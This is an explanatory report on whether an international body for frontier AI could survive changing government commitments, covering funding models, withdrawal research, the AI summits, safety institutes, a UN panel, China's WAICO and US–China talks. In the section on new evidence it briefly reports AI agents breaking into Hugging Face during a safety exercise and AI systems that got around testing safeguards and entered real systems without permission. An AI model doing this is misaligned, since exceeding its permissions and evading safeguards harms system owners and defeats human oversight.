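# Can international institutions for frontier AI survive shifting national commitments?

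## What would an international AI body do, and what would it mean for it to survive?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. A small number of firms, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems, and people everywhere use them or feel their effects. Proposals for an international organisation to deal with them go back more than a decade and multiplied in 2023. Here, an international organisation is a body that at least three states set up by agreement and that has its own permanent staff. Any such body for frontier AI would have to cope with governments changing their minds, since a state that joins in one decade can stop paying, stop cooperating or leave in the next. The two leading AI states, the United States and China, matter far more than the others.

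*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, 2023) summarises the case Ho and ten co-authors made for acting internationally. Someone in one country can misuse an AI system to design a cyber- or bioweapon that harms people in another. An unreliable system used in a high-stakes setting can cause accidents abroad. Governments that hope to gain an edge from fast AI development have a reason to regulate it too lightly, and an outside body could counter this by setting standards and checking whether states meet them. Many countries also lack the money, infrastructure or trained workers to benefit much from AI without help.

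None of this proves that the world needs a new organisation. A state can regulate at home in ways that affect other countries, as with export controls on chips, or governments can give the job to existing bodies. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that people who draw analogies with organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how much states have since come to prefer extending existing institutions over founding new ones.

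### Seven proposed functions

The same review sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, according to what the body would do.

A body for *scientific consensus* would establish what experts know about AI and its risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. It would give governments a common set of facts but leave policy to them. A body for *political consensus and norm-setting* would give governments a place to negotiate shared principles, usually without legal force. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, works this way. *Coordination of policy and regulation* goes further by requiring states to align their own rules with a common standard. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the usual example. Trager and others proposed an AI version in which an organisation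 would certify that a country oversees its AI developers properly, and member states would put up trade barriers against countries without a certificate.

*Enforcement of standards or restrictions* is the role people have in mind when they propose "an IAEA for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and its AI counterpart would inspect large data centres, audit models or track advanced chips. Critics of the analogy point out that the IAEA developed slowly. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, and gained stronger inspection powers only in 1997.

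The usual example of *stabilisation and emergency response* is the Financial Stability Board, in which central bankers, finance ministries and supervisors watch for threats to the financial system. An AI equivalent would warn of incidents early and coordinate the response. The model for *joint research* is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Proposals range from a shared laboratory for AI safety research to a single world facility with a monopoly on the most advanced AI development. The last function is *distribution of benefits and access*. The example is Gavi, a partnership of governments and private donors that supplies vaccines to poor countries.

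One body can combine several functions, as the IAEA does by both promoting nuclear energy and policing it. But the review concludes that most of the proposals are vague about the attributes the institution would need, and Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, adds that they often leave out who would pay.

### How an international organisation is built

Political scientists who count international organisations often rely on the Correlates of War project, whose *IGO codebook v2.1* requires at least three member states, a permanent secretariat (the staff) with a headquarters, and a plenary session (a meeting of all members) at least once every ten years. Most working organisations hold plenaries far more often. Many also have a smaller board that supervises the secretariat between plenaries. The IAEA, for example, has an annual General Conference and a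 Board of Governors with continuing oversight.

A formal organisation rests on a treaty, which binds each state that ratifies it. States can also cooperate through informal bodies, which have neither a treaty nor a secretariat, and some bodies have one without the other. In *Cooperation under Autonomy*, Vabulas and Snidal (2020) list 149 informal bodies, including the G20 and the Proliferation Security Initiative. The United States launched the Initiative in 2003 to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction, and participants decide case by case whether to join an operation. About 32 per cent of the informal bodies deal mainly with security, compared with 4 per cent of formal organisations. Vabulas and Snidal think states choose informality for security matters because it protects their autonomy and their secrets. Governments that see frontier AI as a security matter will have the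 same reasons to prefer informal bodies. But a body without staff cannot inspect a data centre or test a model.

Voting rules determine how much control each member has over decisions. CERN gives each member one vote, whatever it pays. Other organisations weight votes, require supermajorities, or decide by consensus, which can let a single objection stop a decision. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal treat control as one of five features that founders can vary, along with membership, the range of issues covered, the centralisation of tasks and the flexibility of the arrangement. They assume that states choose all five to serve their own goals and will abandon an institution if they do not gain from it in the long run.

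The money comes in four forms, for which the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Budgetary and financial situation of the organizations of the United Nations system* (2024) gives the standard definitions:

- *Assessed contributions* are dues that members owe under the organisation's founding treaty or a similar instrument, shared out by a formula.
- *Voluntary core contributions* are gifts that the organisation can spend on any part of its mandate.
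- *Earmarked contributions* are gifts that the donor restricts to a stated purpose.
- *Other revenue* includes investment income and, in many organisations, fees for services.

Assessed contributions can be based on capacity to pay, as in the UN, where members' shares of the regular budget range from 0.001 per cent to a ceiling of 22 per cent that only the United States reaches. They can also be based on use, as in the International Maritime Organization, which charges by the tonnage of a member's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization, which charges by a member's share of trade.

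Most of the UN's money is earmarked. *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations* (Tamonan, 2026) puts the UN system's 2024 income at $68.3 billion, of which $41.4 billion was earmarked and $13.8 billion assessed. Core gifts and other revenue brought in about $5.3 billion each. These four figures fall some $2.5 billion short of the total, and the article does not explain the gap. Earmarking lets a government that has lost a vote in the plenary still fund the projects it likes and attach conditions, such as a ban on spending the money in countries under its sanctions. Curl describes this as a way around the organisation's formal governance.

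### Four ways a state's support can fail

*Withdrawal* is the formal act of leaving, which has a date and is usually announced by letter. Borzyskowski and Vabulas find in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some departures hasten an organisation's death, while the exit of a regional power can prompt reform.

*Withholding* means remaining a member but deliberately not paying dues. It is narrower than arrears, which includes any overdue payment. Greece, for example, could not pay its CERN dues during its debt crisis in 2011, and CERN suspended them for a time under a new payment plan. The UN now has a far larger problem. In late January 2026 the Secretary-General warned of "imminent financial collapse" because of unpaid dues, the overwhelming majority of them owed by the United States (Hendra 2026, *Cut to the Quick*). Organisations can punish non-payment by suspending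 a state's vote, as the UN did to Lebanon in 2023, or by suspending services to it. Losing a voluntary contribution can do as much damage, but organisations can't punish a state for ending one, because the state never owed it. The UN's *SG report on the QCPR* (2025), a review of the UN's development work, found that each of the ten largest development bodies got between 47 and 78 per cent of its government funding in 2023 from five states.

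A state can also remain a *nominal member*, belonging to an organisation without cooperating in it. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) opens with the example of the Arab Maghreb Union, an economic organisation of North African states founded at the end of the 1980s. It went dormant four months after its founding without any member leaving, though it held meetings until 1994. An attempt to revive it in 2001 collapsed when Morocco's foreign minister stayed away, and its members did not all meet again until 2012.

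The remaining failure is *blocking or steering*, in which a state uses the rights or influence that membership gives it to stop the organisation from acting or to shape what it does. The Maghreb Union's meetings ended in 1994 because Libya refused to take over the presidency when its turn came. Steering is harder to prove. Curl repeats some observers' complaint that the World Health Organization was slow to declare Covid-19 an emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions, but a complaint about motives is weak evidence. A paying member in good standing can do either, so neither will show up in a budget report.

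### Formal and working survival

An organisation has *formal survival* as long as it exists in law and has members, and *working survival* as long as it performs the tasks it was created for. Researchers have often measured only formal survival. One widely used dataset, for example, codes the Arab Maghreb Union as "1", meaning in existence, for every year after its founding.

More than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations*, but that count excludes those that still operate but achieve little. Gray called these zombies, and classified nearly 38 per cent of the international economic organisations in her sample this way. She counted an organisation as alive only if it met at least once a year and made some progress on its mandate.

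An invented case shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose forty states set up an AI inspectorate by treaty to visit each of the world's 50 largest AI data centres twice a year, or 100 visits in all. Thirty of the centres are in state A, twelve in state B and eight in other member states. The inspectorate's budget is $100 million a year, with $50 million for headquarters and permanent staff and $500,000 for each visit. State A pays 22 per cent of the budget, the most the UN charges any one member for its regular budget.

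In the fourth year, a new government in A closes its data centres to foreign inspectors pending a security review, which is never completed, and visits fall from 100 to 40. B then closes its own centres because A's are shut, and visits fall to 16. The treaty is still in force, all forty states are still members and pay their dues on time, and the plenary meets every year, but nobody is inspecting 42 of the 50 centres.

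Suppose instead that A still allows visits to its data centres but refuses to pay. The budget drops to $78 million, headquarters costs $50 million, and the remaining $28 million buys 56 visits, enough to see every centre once. This result depends on the overheads. If headquarters cost $70 million and each visit $0.3 million, the same loss would leave money for only 26 visits, and with overheads above $78 million there would be none. But other members could make up A's $22 million if they cared enough, whereas they could not provide access to A's data centres.

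A hollow organisation may still be worth keeping. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, compares an organisation's meetings and outputs with its own past record, and would class the shut-out inspectorate as stagnating because it meets as before but produces less. She points out that a dormant body can preserve legal authority and institutional memory at low cost until politics changes. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States created in 1948 to help run the Marshall Plan, had lost its main purpose by the late 1950s. Its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD. That was a success for the institution, although the OECD does different work. If the AI inspectorate became a publisher of economic statistics, it would have survived formally but would have failed at its job.

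### What each function needs from a leading AI state

The inspectorate is an extreme case, because its work stops the day access stops. Other functions could continue for years with only a leading AI state's money, or with only its *tolerance*, meaning that the state does not join or help, but lets its scientists and firms take part and does not press other governments to stay out. The cost ranges below come from Curl's review of the budgets of 20 existing organisations; he prices norm-setting and regulatory coordination together. The last column is a judgement about how each function works.

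| Function | Estimated yearly cost | What a leading AI state must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | $5–50 million | Tolerance |
| Norm-setting | $50–500 million | Attendance and assent at intervals |
| Coordination of regulation | $50–500 million | National rules that match the standard |
| Enforcement | $50–500 million | Daily access to sites, records and models |
| Emergency response | $100 million–1 billion | Daily reporting of incidents |
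| Joint research | $1–10 billion | Money and chips; daily model access for some research |
| Benefit sharing | $1–10 billion | Money, and permission for its firms to supply |

Enforcement is fairly cheap, judging by the budgets of existing agencies. In 2023, the IAEA's regular budget was about $460 million, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants, had a budget of about $84 million. A group of mid-sized countries could pay for either. Curl therefore sees political feasibility as the larger barrier, and asks why a country that can set standards and write export controls with a few allies would defer to an international agency.

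A joint research laboratory could train its own models or study the safety of the firms' frontier models. Training models takes so much computing power that Curl doubts governments could match the largest technology firms, but once the laboratory has the machines, it can work without anyone's ongoing permission. Studying the firms' models costs much less, but the laboratory then depends on the firms, and the governments above them, for access. Ho lists this dependence among the main doubts about an international AI safety project.

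Building scientific consensus looks like the safest function, since a panel can work from published research and the IPCC costs only about $10 million a year. But an AI panel would also depend partly on AI companies, because they hold much of the evidence about frontier AI, whereas climate scientists have rich public data. Without the companies' cooperation, the panel could still publish on schedule, but it would have less and less to say about the newest systems.

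## How steady have governments been about AI cooperation so far?

Governments began meeting about frontier AI in November 2023, when Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration accepting that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm and promising to work together on the risks. Since then the United States has gone from drafting UN resolutions on AI to voting against a UN panel on it, and China has founded an AI organisation of its own. Yet in the autumn of 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI accidents.

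### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The list of signatories has changed at every summit. In Seoul, in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement; China took part but did not sign. France hosted the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025 and added subjects such as the future of work. About 60 countries signed the closing statement, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. In his speech, US Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. A year later, in New Delhi, nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration, including China, the United States and Britain.

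The New Delhi declaration is weak evidence that cooperation has recovered. It was voluntary and dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI, which made it easier to sign. The US government could endorse it and, at the same summit, repeat that it rejected global governance of AI. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a policy memo written by 30 authors shortly before the Paris meeting, partly anticipated this. It warned that a wider agenda could draw the summits into general arguments about technology, such as how to regulate social media, and away from the few countries and firms that build the most advanced systems.

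### The safety institutes and their new names

An AI safety institute is a national government body that tests advanced AI systems. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit. Britain had put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, while Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one in its 2024 budget. In November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, nine countries and the EU sent representatives to San Francisco for the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. China was not a member of the network.

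Both founders soon dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US center still tests models for cyber and biological dangers, but it also has orders to guard American firms against foreign rules that the department considers burdensome. The network dropped the word in December 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

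Cooperation probably weakened less than one might infer from the new names. The United States stayed in the network, and testers can do much the same work whether their governments call it safety, security or measurement. But continued membership is weak evidence of commitment, because the network has no treaty or dues, each government pays for its own institute, and a member that loses interest can simply stop sending people.

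### A scientific report and a UN panel

The governments at Bletchley also asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead a review of the evidence on advanced AI. About 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate experts to advise him, and Britain pays for the secretariat. His team published the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, although the United States declined to back the second.

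The American change of course is easiest to date at the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution on safe AI without a vote, with more than 120 co-sponsors. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. In August 2025, again without a vote, the Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every UN member. But in February 2026, a month after Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations, the Assembly approved the panel's experts by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

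The panel went ahead and released its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in an AI debate, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Funding is the weak point, because the panel and the Dialogue both rely on the staff of a UN that is short of cash.

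### China's organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. The proposal did not win formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, but representatives of 29 countries signed a founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres attended and called the new body a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. None of the 29 countries belongs to the G7 or the EU, according to The Business Times' *Waico*.

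Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists all eight. The total has since reached 38.

After signing a treaty, a state must ratify or accept it, and the agreement must enter into force. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that China had been the first to ratify the WAICO agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale*. Russia's government has accepted it. A notice on a Russian business site, Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, gives 26 November 2026 as the effective date of both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it. The date may well belong only to the decree, so it doesn't establish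 that WAICO legally exists.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the agreement provides for two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. He thinks WAICO could issue binding principles on AI regulation without a further treaty. For now its stated functions are milder. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists them as harmonising technical standards, making systems work with one another and supporting open-source software. None of these would oblige China to show its own developers' models to outsiders. Beijing has supported international AI bodies more steadily than Washington has, but this support has required few concessions.

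Analysts at CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, noted in August that little was known about how WAICO would operate or who would fund it. They also noted that Xi Jinping had promised Chinese AI training for developing countries. If China pays for most of WAICO's work, the organisation will depend on one government's goodwill, much as older bodies have depended on Washington's.

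### What there is to leave

Of the arrangements below, only WAICO has both a founding treaty and a planned secretariat of its own, so it is the only one that could meet the usual definition of an international organisation.

| Body | Members | Legal basis | Who pays | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | None fixed; the host invites | Non-binding declarations | Mostly the host | Stays away or does not sign |
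| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at the first meeting | Non-binding statement | Each government, for its own institute | Stops taking part |
| International AI Safety Report | About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers | Request from the Bletchley summit | Britain | Stops nominating, or withholds its backing |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, not states | General Assembly resolution | The UN's funders, through its staff | Has no membership to give up |
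| Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | General Assembly resolution | The UN's funders, through its staff | Stays away |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | Treaty | China hosts; little known about dues in August 2026 | Does not ratify or, once a party, gives formal notice |
| US–China dialogue | Two | Summit understanding, in two separate texts | Each side | Stops meeting |

A government can drop most of these without writing a letter, which also makes them cheap to join.

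### The autumn of 2026

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It had 22 supporters at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. One of them was Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission, so at most 21 countries had signed. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy think tank, slightly overstates the number as 22 countries. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Spain and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France.

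The signatories want AI developers to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess it. They want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their boldest request is for UN members to "explore" a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross agreed thresholds. The call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds.

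By late November, 32 states and the Commission supported the call, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, quoted in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. That is at least 11 more states in two months, though it doesn't settle whether the signatories could run such an institution without the two leading AI states. Emmanuel Macron had meanwhile launched his own call from Paris, which Gill said was backed by 17 states and 10 AI developers. These groups also overlap with China's. Kazakhstan was a founding signatory of WAICO and its leader also signed the Nordic call, so some governments evidently see no need to choose between the two.

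The United States and China took a separate route. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI. After Xi visited Washington in September, each government published its own version of the next steps, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange *by* November. China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and placed the exchange *in* November. Both versions include a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

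In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a shared threshold for notifying each other. He also expected them to need dedicated technical staff. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

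The UN and Barbados held the year's last big meeting, the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, on 23 November. Gill had said beforehand that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome, and that he expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend. In his speech, Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that at the closing press conference he described the call from Bridgetown more modestly, as one for states to "begin discussions" on a framework.

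Gill described the framework as a structure that countries could use to build their own safety systems. It would not be a treaty or a regulation. Guterres wants it to include independent testing of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents, but Berliner Zeitung found no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. The newspaper also noted that the hosts' closing declaration contained no firm pledges of money. Guterres has proposed a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, with a first target of about $3 billion, but the declaration names no donors for it.

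Guterres's one-year deadline is short. Just before the summit, governments in the long-running Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had agreed to little more than continuing the talks until 2028. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold states to the deadline.

### New governments and new evidence

Most of the American retreat from AI cooperation from 2025 onwards followed from the 2024 presidential election. Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Within six months his administration had refused to sign the Paris summit declaration and remade the US AI Safety Institute. The change of president explains the reversal far better than anything researchers learned about AI in those months.

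Britain shows that a state's position can change without an election at home, and perhaps because of one abroad. It had the same government before and after it refused to sign in Paris, and the same ministers were in place when it renamed its institute a few days later. A wish to stay close to Washington might explain both decisions, but so might the reasons that British ministers gave.

The moves towards cooperation in 2026 look more like responses to evidence. In February the Trump administration voted against the UN panel, and in May it agreed to talk to China about AI. In between, the American developer Anthropic had decided not to release its Mythos model to the public, for fear that hackers would exploit it. Bessent said then that the two countries wanted to keep such models away from "non-state actors", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports.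 In July nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The Nordic call cited AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. According to Gill, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN's high-level week in September, up from three in 2017.

The timing doesn't prove that the incidents changed policy. Trump and Xi had trade to discuss anyway, and an agreement to keep talking is one of the easier outcomes for a summit to produce. Dangerous capabilities are also valuable, so evidence of them can make a government more eager to win the race. McGuire argues that talks are so hard because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

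Even when the Trump administration did respond to the risk, it accepted only some forms of cooperation. On 22 September, according to Aguirre's institute, Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Three days later the White House announced the dialogue with China. Two-way talks leave Washington more control than an international secretariat would. More alarming evidence might therefore lead to more hotlines but not to the institution sought in the Nordic call.

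A new US president takes office in January 2029, so an organisation that opened at the start of 2027 would go through its first change of US president within about two years.

### Would more structure have helped?

The summits had no treaty or permanent staff, but the first two worked well. Velasco and colleagues consider this informality a strength. Regular meetings gave governments and companies deadlines, and in Seoul states got companies to promise to present their risk-management plans in Paris. This might suggest that members' commitment matters more than formal structure.

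But the same paper argued that commitment was not enough. It said the summit series relied heavily on its hosts, and that later hosts might lack the early ones' expertise in AI safety. It recommended keeping a small team on from one summit to the next, having past, present and future hosts plan together, and choosing each host two years ahead.

The Paris summit was the first real test, and it took place after the paper was written. A standing team might have kept frontier AI at the centre of the agenda, but it's hard to see how it would have persuaded the United States to sign the declaration. The new administration objected to international AI rules themselves, not to how France ran the meeting. In that respect, the argument that commitment matters more than structure holds up.

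The UN panel is a limited counterexample. The United States opposed the appointment of its members but lost, because the General Assembly can decide by vote. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have stopped the panel before it met. So structure did matter in this case, where one powerful member had changed its position and nearly all the others had not.

However, the panel needs very little from the United States. A vote of 117 to 2 would not get inspectors into American data centres. None of the bodies founded since Bletchley has asked a government for anything like that, or for dues large enough to cause a domestic dispute, yet the United States has backed away from several of them.

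## Why do states join international bodies, and when do they stop supporting them?

Much of what an international body produces benefits members and non-members alike. If inspectors stop someone from building a dangerous AI system, every country is safer, including those that paid nothing for the inspectors. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. Groups tend to supply too little of it because each member does best when the others pay, and if enough members reason this way, nobody pays. Mancur Olson explained this free-rider problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

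Suppose that every $1 million spent on testing AI systems is worth $100,000 to each of 40 countries. Together they gain $4 million, but a country that pays the $1 million alone gets back only a tenth of it. A country with far more at stake might still pay. If one of the 40 valued the same testing at $1.5 million, it would pay the full cost, and the other 39 would have little reason to help. The testing would then depend on that one country's continued willingness to pay.

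Olson also thought that small groups cope better with this problem than large ones. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) use his point in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* to argue that a body can sometimes act more easily after losing members.

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) is the classic account of why self-interested states cooperate. As von Borzyskowski and Vabulas summarise it, institutions give states information, make agreements easier to reach and make the same states more likely to deal with each other again. In AI, the information might be whether other governments really test their developers' models. Agreement would be easier to reach because one treaty could settle for 40 governments what would otherwise take 780 separate agreements between pairs.

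Repeated dealings give states a reason to cooperate, because a state that cheats now can lose its partners' cooperation later. Suppose a government gains $10 million a year from cooperating, but could gain $30 million once by cheating, after which the others would stop cooperating with it. It keeps its word if it expects four more years of cooperation, worth $40 million, but cheats if it cares only about the two years before the next election, worth $20 million. Koremenos and colleagues accept that repeated dealings make cooperation possible, but think cooperation breaks down easily when many states are involved, when they cannot see what the others are doing, or when they disagree about how to share the gains.

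### The participation constraint

Membership has to be worth more to a state than it costs. Political scientists call this the participation constraint, and for a state that is already a member it can be written like this:

*E* + *P* + *R* > *D* + *B*

- *E* is the value of excludable benefits, which the body can deny to non-members.
- *P* is the value to the state of the extra public good that its own membership adds.
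- *R* is the reputational cost of leaving.
- *D* is the state's dues.
- *B* is the cost of being bound, such as delays to its developers or the exposure of secrets.

The state stays as long as the left side is larger. *P* is usually much smaller than the total public good, because a state that leaves still benefits from what the others keep producing. *P* may be close to zero for a small country, but it could be large for a leading AI state, since inspections that exclude its data centres would miss much of the danger.

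The table applies the formula to a leading AI state and a middle power, using invented figures in millions of dollars a year. In each country, a new government then takes office and considers AI half as dangerous as its predecessor did, which halves *P*.

| | Leading AI state, old government | Leading AI state, new government | Middle power, old government | Middle power, new government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
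| Excludable benefits (*E*) | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Added public good (*P*) | 150 | 75 | 2 | 1 |
| Reputational cost of leaving (*R*) | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Dues (*D*) | 22 | 22 | 3 | 3 |
| Cost of being bound (*B*) | 200 | 200 | 5 | 5 |
| Net value of staying | +28 | −47 | +34 | +33 |

The leading AI state leaves and the middle power stays, although both governments changed their minds by the same proportion. The middle power stays because it belonged mainly for the excludable benefits, which its new government values as much as the old one did. The leading AI state belonged mainly because it thought its membership made the world safer, and an election can change that belief.

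Even with its dues waived, the leading AI state would be $25 million a year worse off as a member, so the body would have to offer it more benefits or impose fewer constraints on it. Its departure would also hurt the middle power. If most of the middle power's excludable benefits came from access to the leading state's models, *E* might fall from 30 to 5, and the middle power's margin would shrink from 33 to 8.

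Threatening to exclude a state is a weak way of making it follow the rules. In *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) had expected states to restrict membership to keep out cheats. All three of their project's case studies that addressed the question contradicted this, and they noted that organisations rarely expel anyone. They give the example of German factories dumping chemicals in a river that flows to the Netherlands. Keeping Germany out of a clean-water agreement would not help the Dutch, who would do better to pay Germany to join. A leading AI state is in Germany's position, since its developers are the reason for having the agreement.

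Reputational damage is the hardest of the five terms to measure. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, argue that other governments and market analysts see leaving as going back on a commitment, and trust the state less. Their 2024 paper cites research by Bakaki and Böhmelt, who found that states which leave economic organisations are less likely to make bilateral trade agreements the following year. Perhaps these states already wanted fewer agreements before they left. As a counterexample, the same paper cites Peinhardt and Wellhausen, who found that states leaving investment treaties kept most of their legal protections because other treaties overlapped with the ones they had left. A very large economy may also lose less by leaving, since other states can hardly avoid dealing with it.

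### Why one government's promise may not bind the next

The United States has repeatedly left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Ronald Reagan's government gave notice of withdrawal in 1983, and George W. Bush's rejoined in 2003. The country left again in 2018 under Donald Trump and returned in 2023 under Joe Biden. In 2025 Trump's second administration announced another withdrawal, which takes effect on 31 December 2026.

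Changes of party explain only part of this, since Reagan and Bush were both Republicans. According to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), Bush's government recognised that UNESCO had reformed its budget and hiring, but also wanted international support for the war in Iraq. Biden's government wanted to stop China from gaining influence while the United States was absent. Both governments saw new value in membership, partly for reasons that had little to do with UNESCO's work.

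A new government can reassess all of its country's memberships in international bodies at once. In February 2025, Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025).

States may also stop supporting a body for budgetary reasons. A treaty may oblige a state to pay its dues, but in many countries the legislature has to approve the money every year, and legislators who never negotiated the treaty may prefer to spend it elsewhere. After an austerity budget in the early 2010s, Canada left the UN World Tourism Organization, the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Exhibitions Bureau. *D* seems to have mattered here after all, perhaps because Canada had little else at stake in these bodies.

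A state whose relative power is declining expects to have less influence later, so it has a reason to demand changes now and to threaten to leave if it doesn't get them. A rising state can wait until it has more influence. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states are more likely to leave when their power is declining. If the same holds for power in AI, the member most likely to leave might be a leading AI state that sees its lead shrinking.

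Domestic politics can also keep a state in an international body. In 2023, Congress barred any president from taking the United States out of NATO without Senate consent or an act of Congress. In parliamentary systems, a coalition partner may have an informal veto over leaving. The draft paper *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* (Weyrauch, 2021) sets out two opposite predictions about coalitions. Their members might restrain each other, or coalitions might act more rashly because voters can't tell which party to blame.

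### What predicts withdrawal

In 2019 von Borzyskowski and Vabulas published a statistical study of 493 international organisations, which found about 200 withdrawals since 1945. The study counted each year of a state's membership in an organisation as one observation, and Weyrauch puts the number of observations in its models at between about 150,000 and 420,000. States withdrew in about 0.04 per cent of these membership years. At that rate, an organisation with 40 members would lose one member about every 60 years.

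One study of why states leave international organisations tested explanations based on domestic politics, the organisation's features and relations between states, and found that relations between states mattered most. A state was more likely to leave if its preferences had moved away from those of the other members, or if other states had already left. Withdrawal also depended partly on how democratic the state and the organisation were.

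The study found no link between nationalism and withdrawal. This part of the analysis covered only 1975 to 2014 because political data for earlier years were unavailable. It used a database of party positions to code nationalism in the executive, the government and the opposition, with two measures for each. The political scientist Choi objected that a leader can be more nationalist than his party's platform, and found that nationalism was an important driver of withdrawal. The reply was that the study concerned states, in which parliaments and referendums also shape decisions, though leaders' nationalism might matter more in recent American cases. Those cases matter most for an AI body, so the null result is not very reassuring.

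Diverging preferences are also a poor guide to any one state's behaviour. Weyrauch points out that the 2019 models leave unexplained a huge number of "non-exits", cases where a state's preferences had moved away from those of the other members but it stayed. In Good Authority, a political science website, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest some reasons: governments don't like to write off what they have already invested in membership, leaving involves paperwork and waiting periods, and staying is the default. A state may therefore stay for years after the left side of the formula has fallen below the right.

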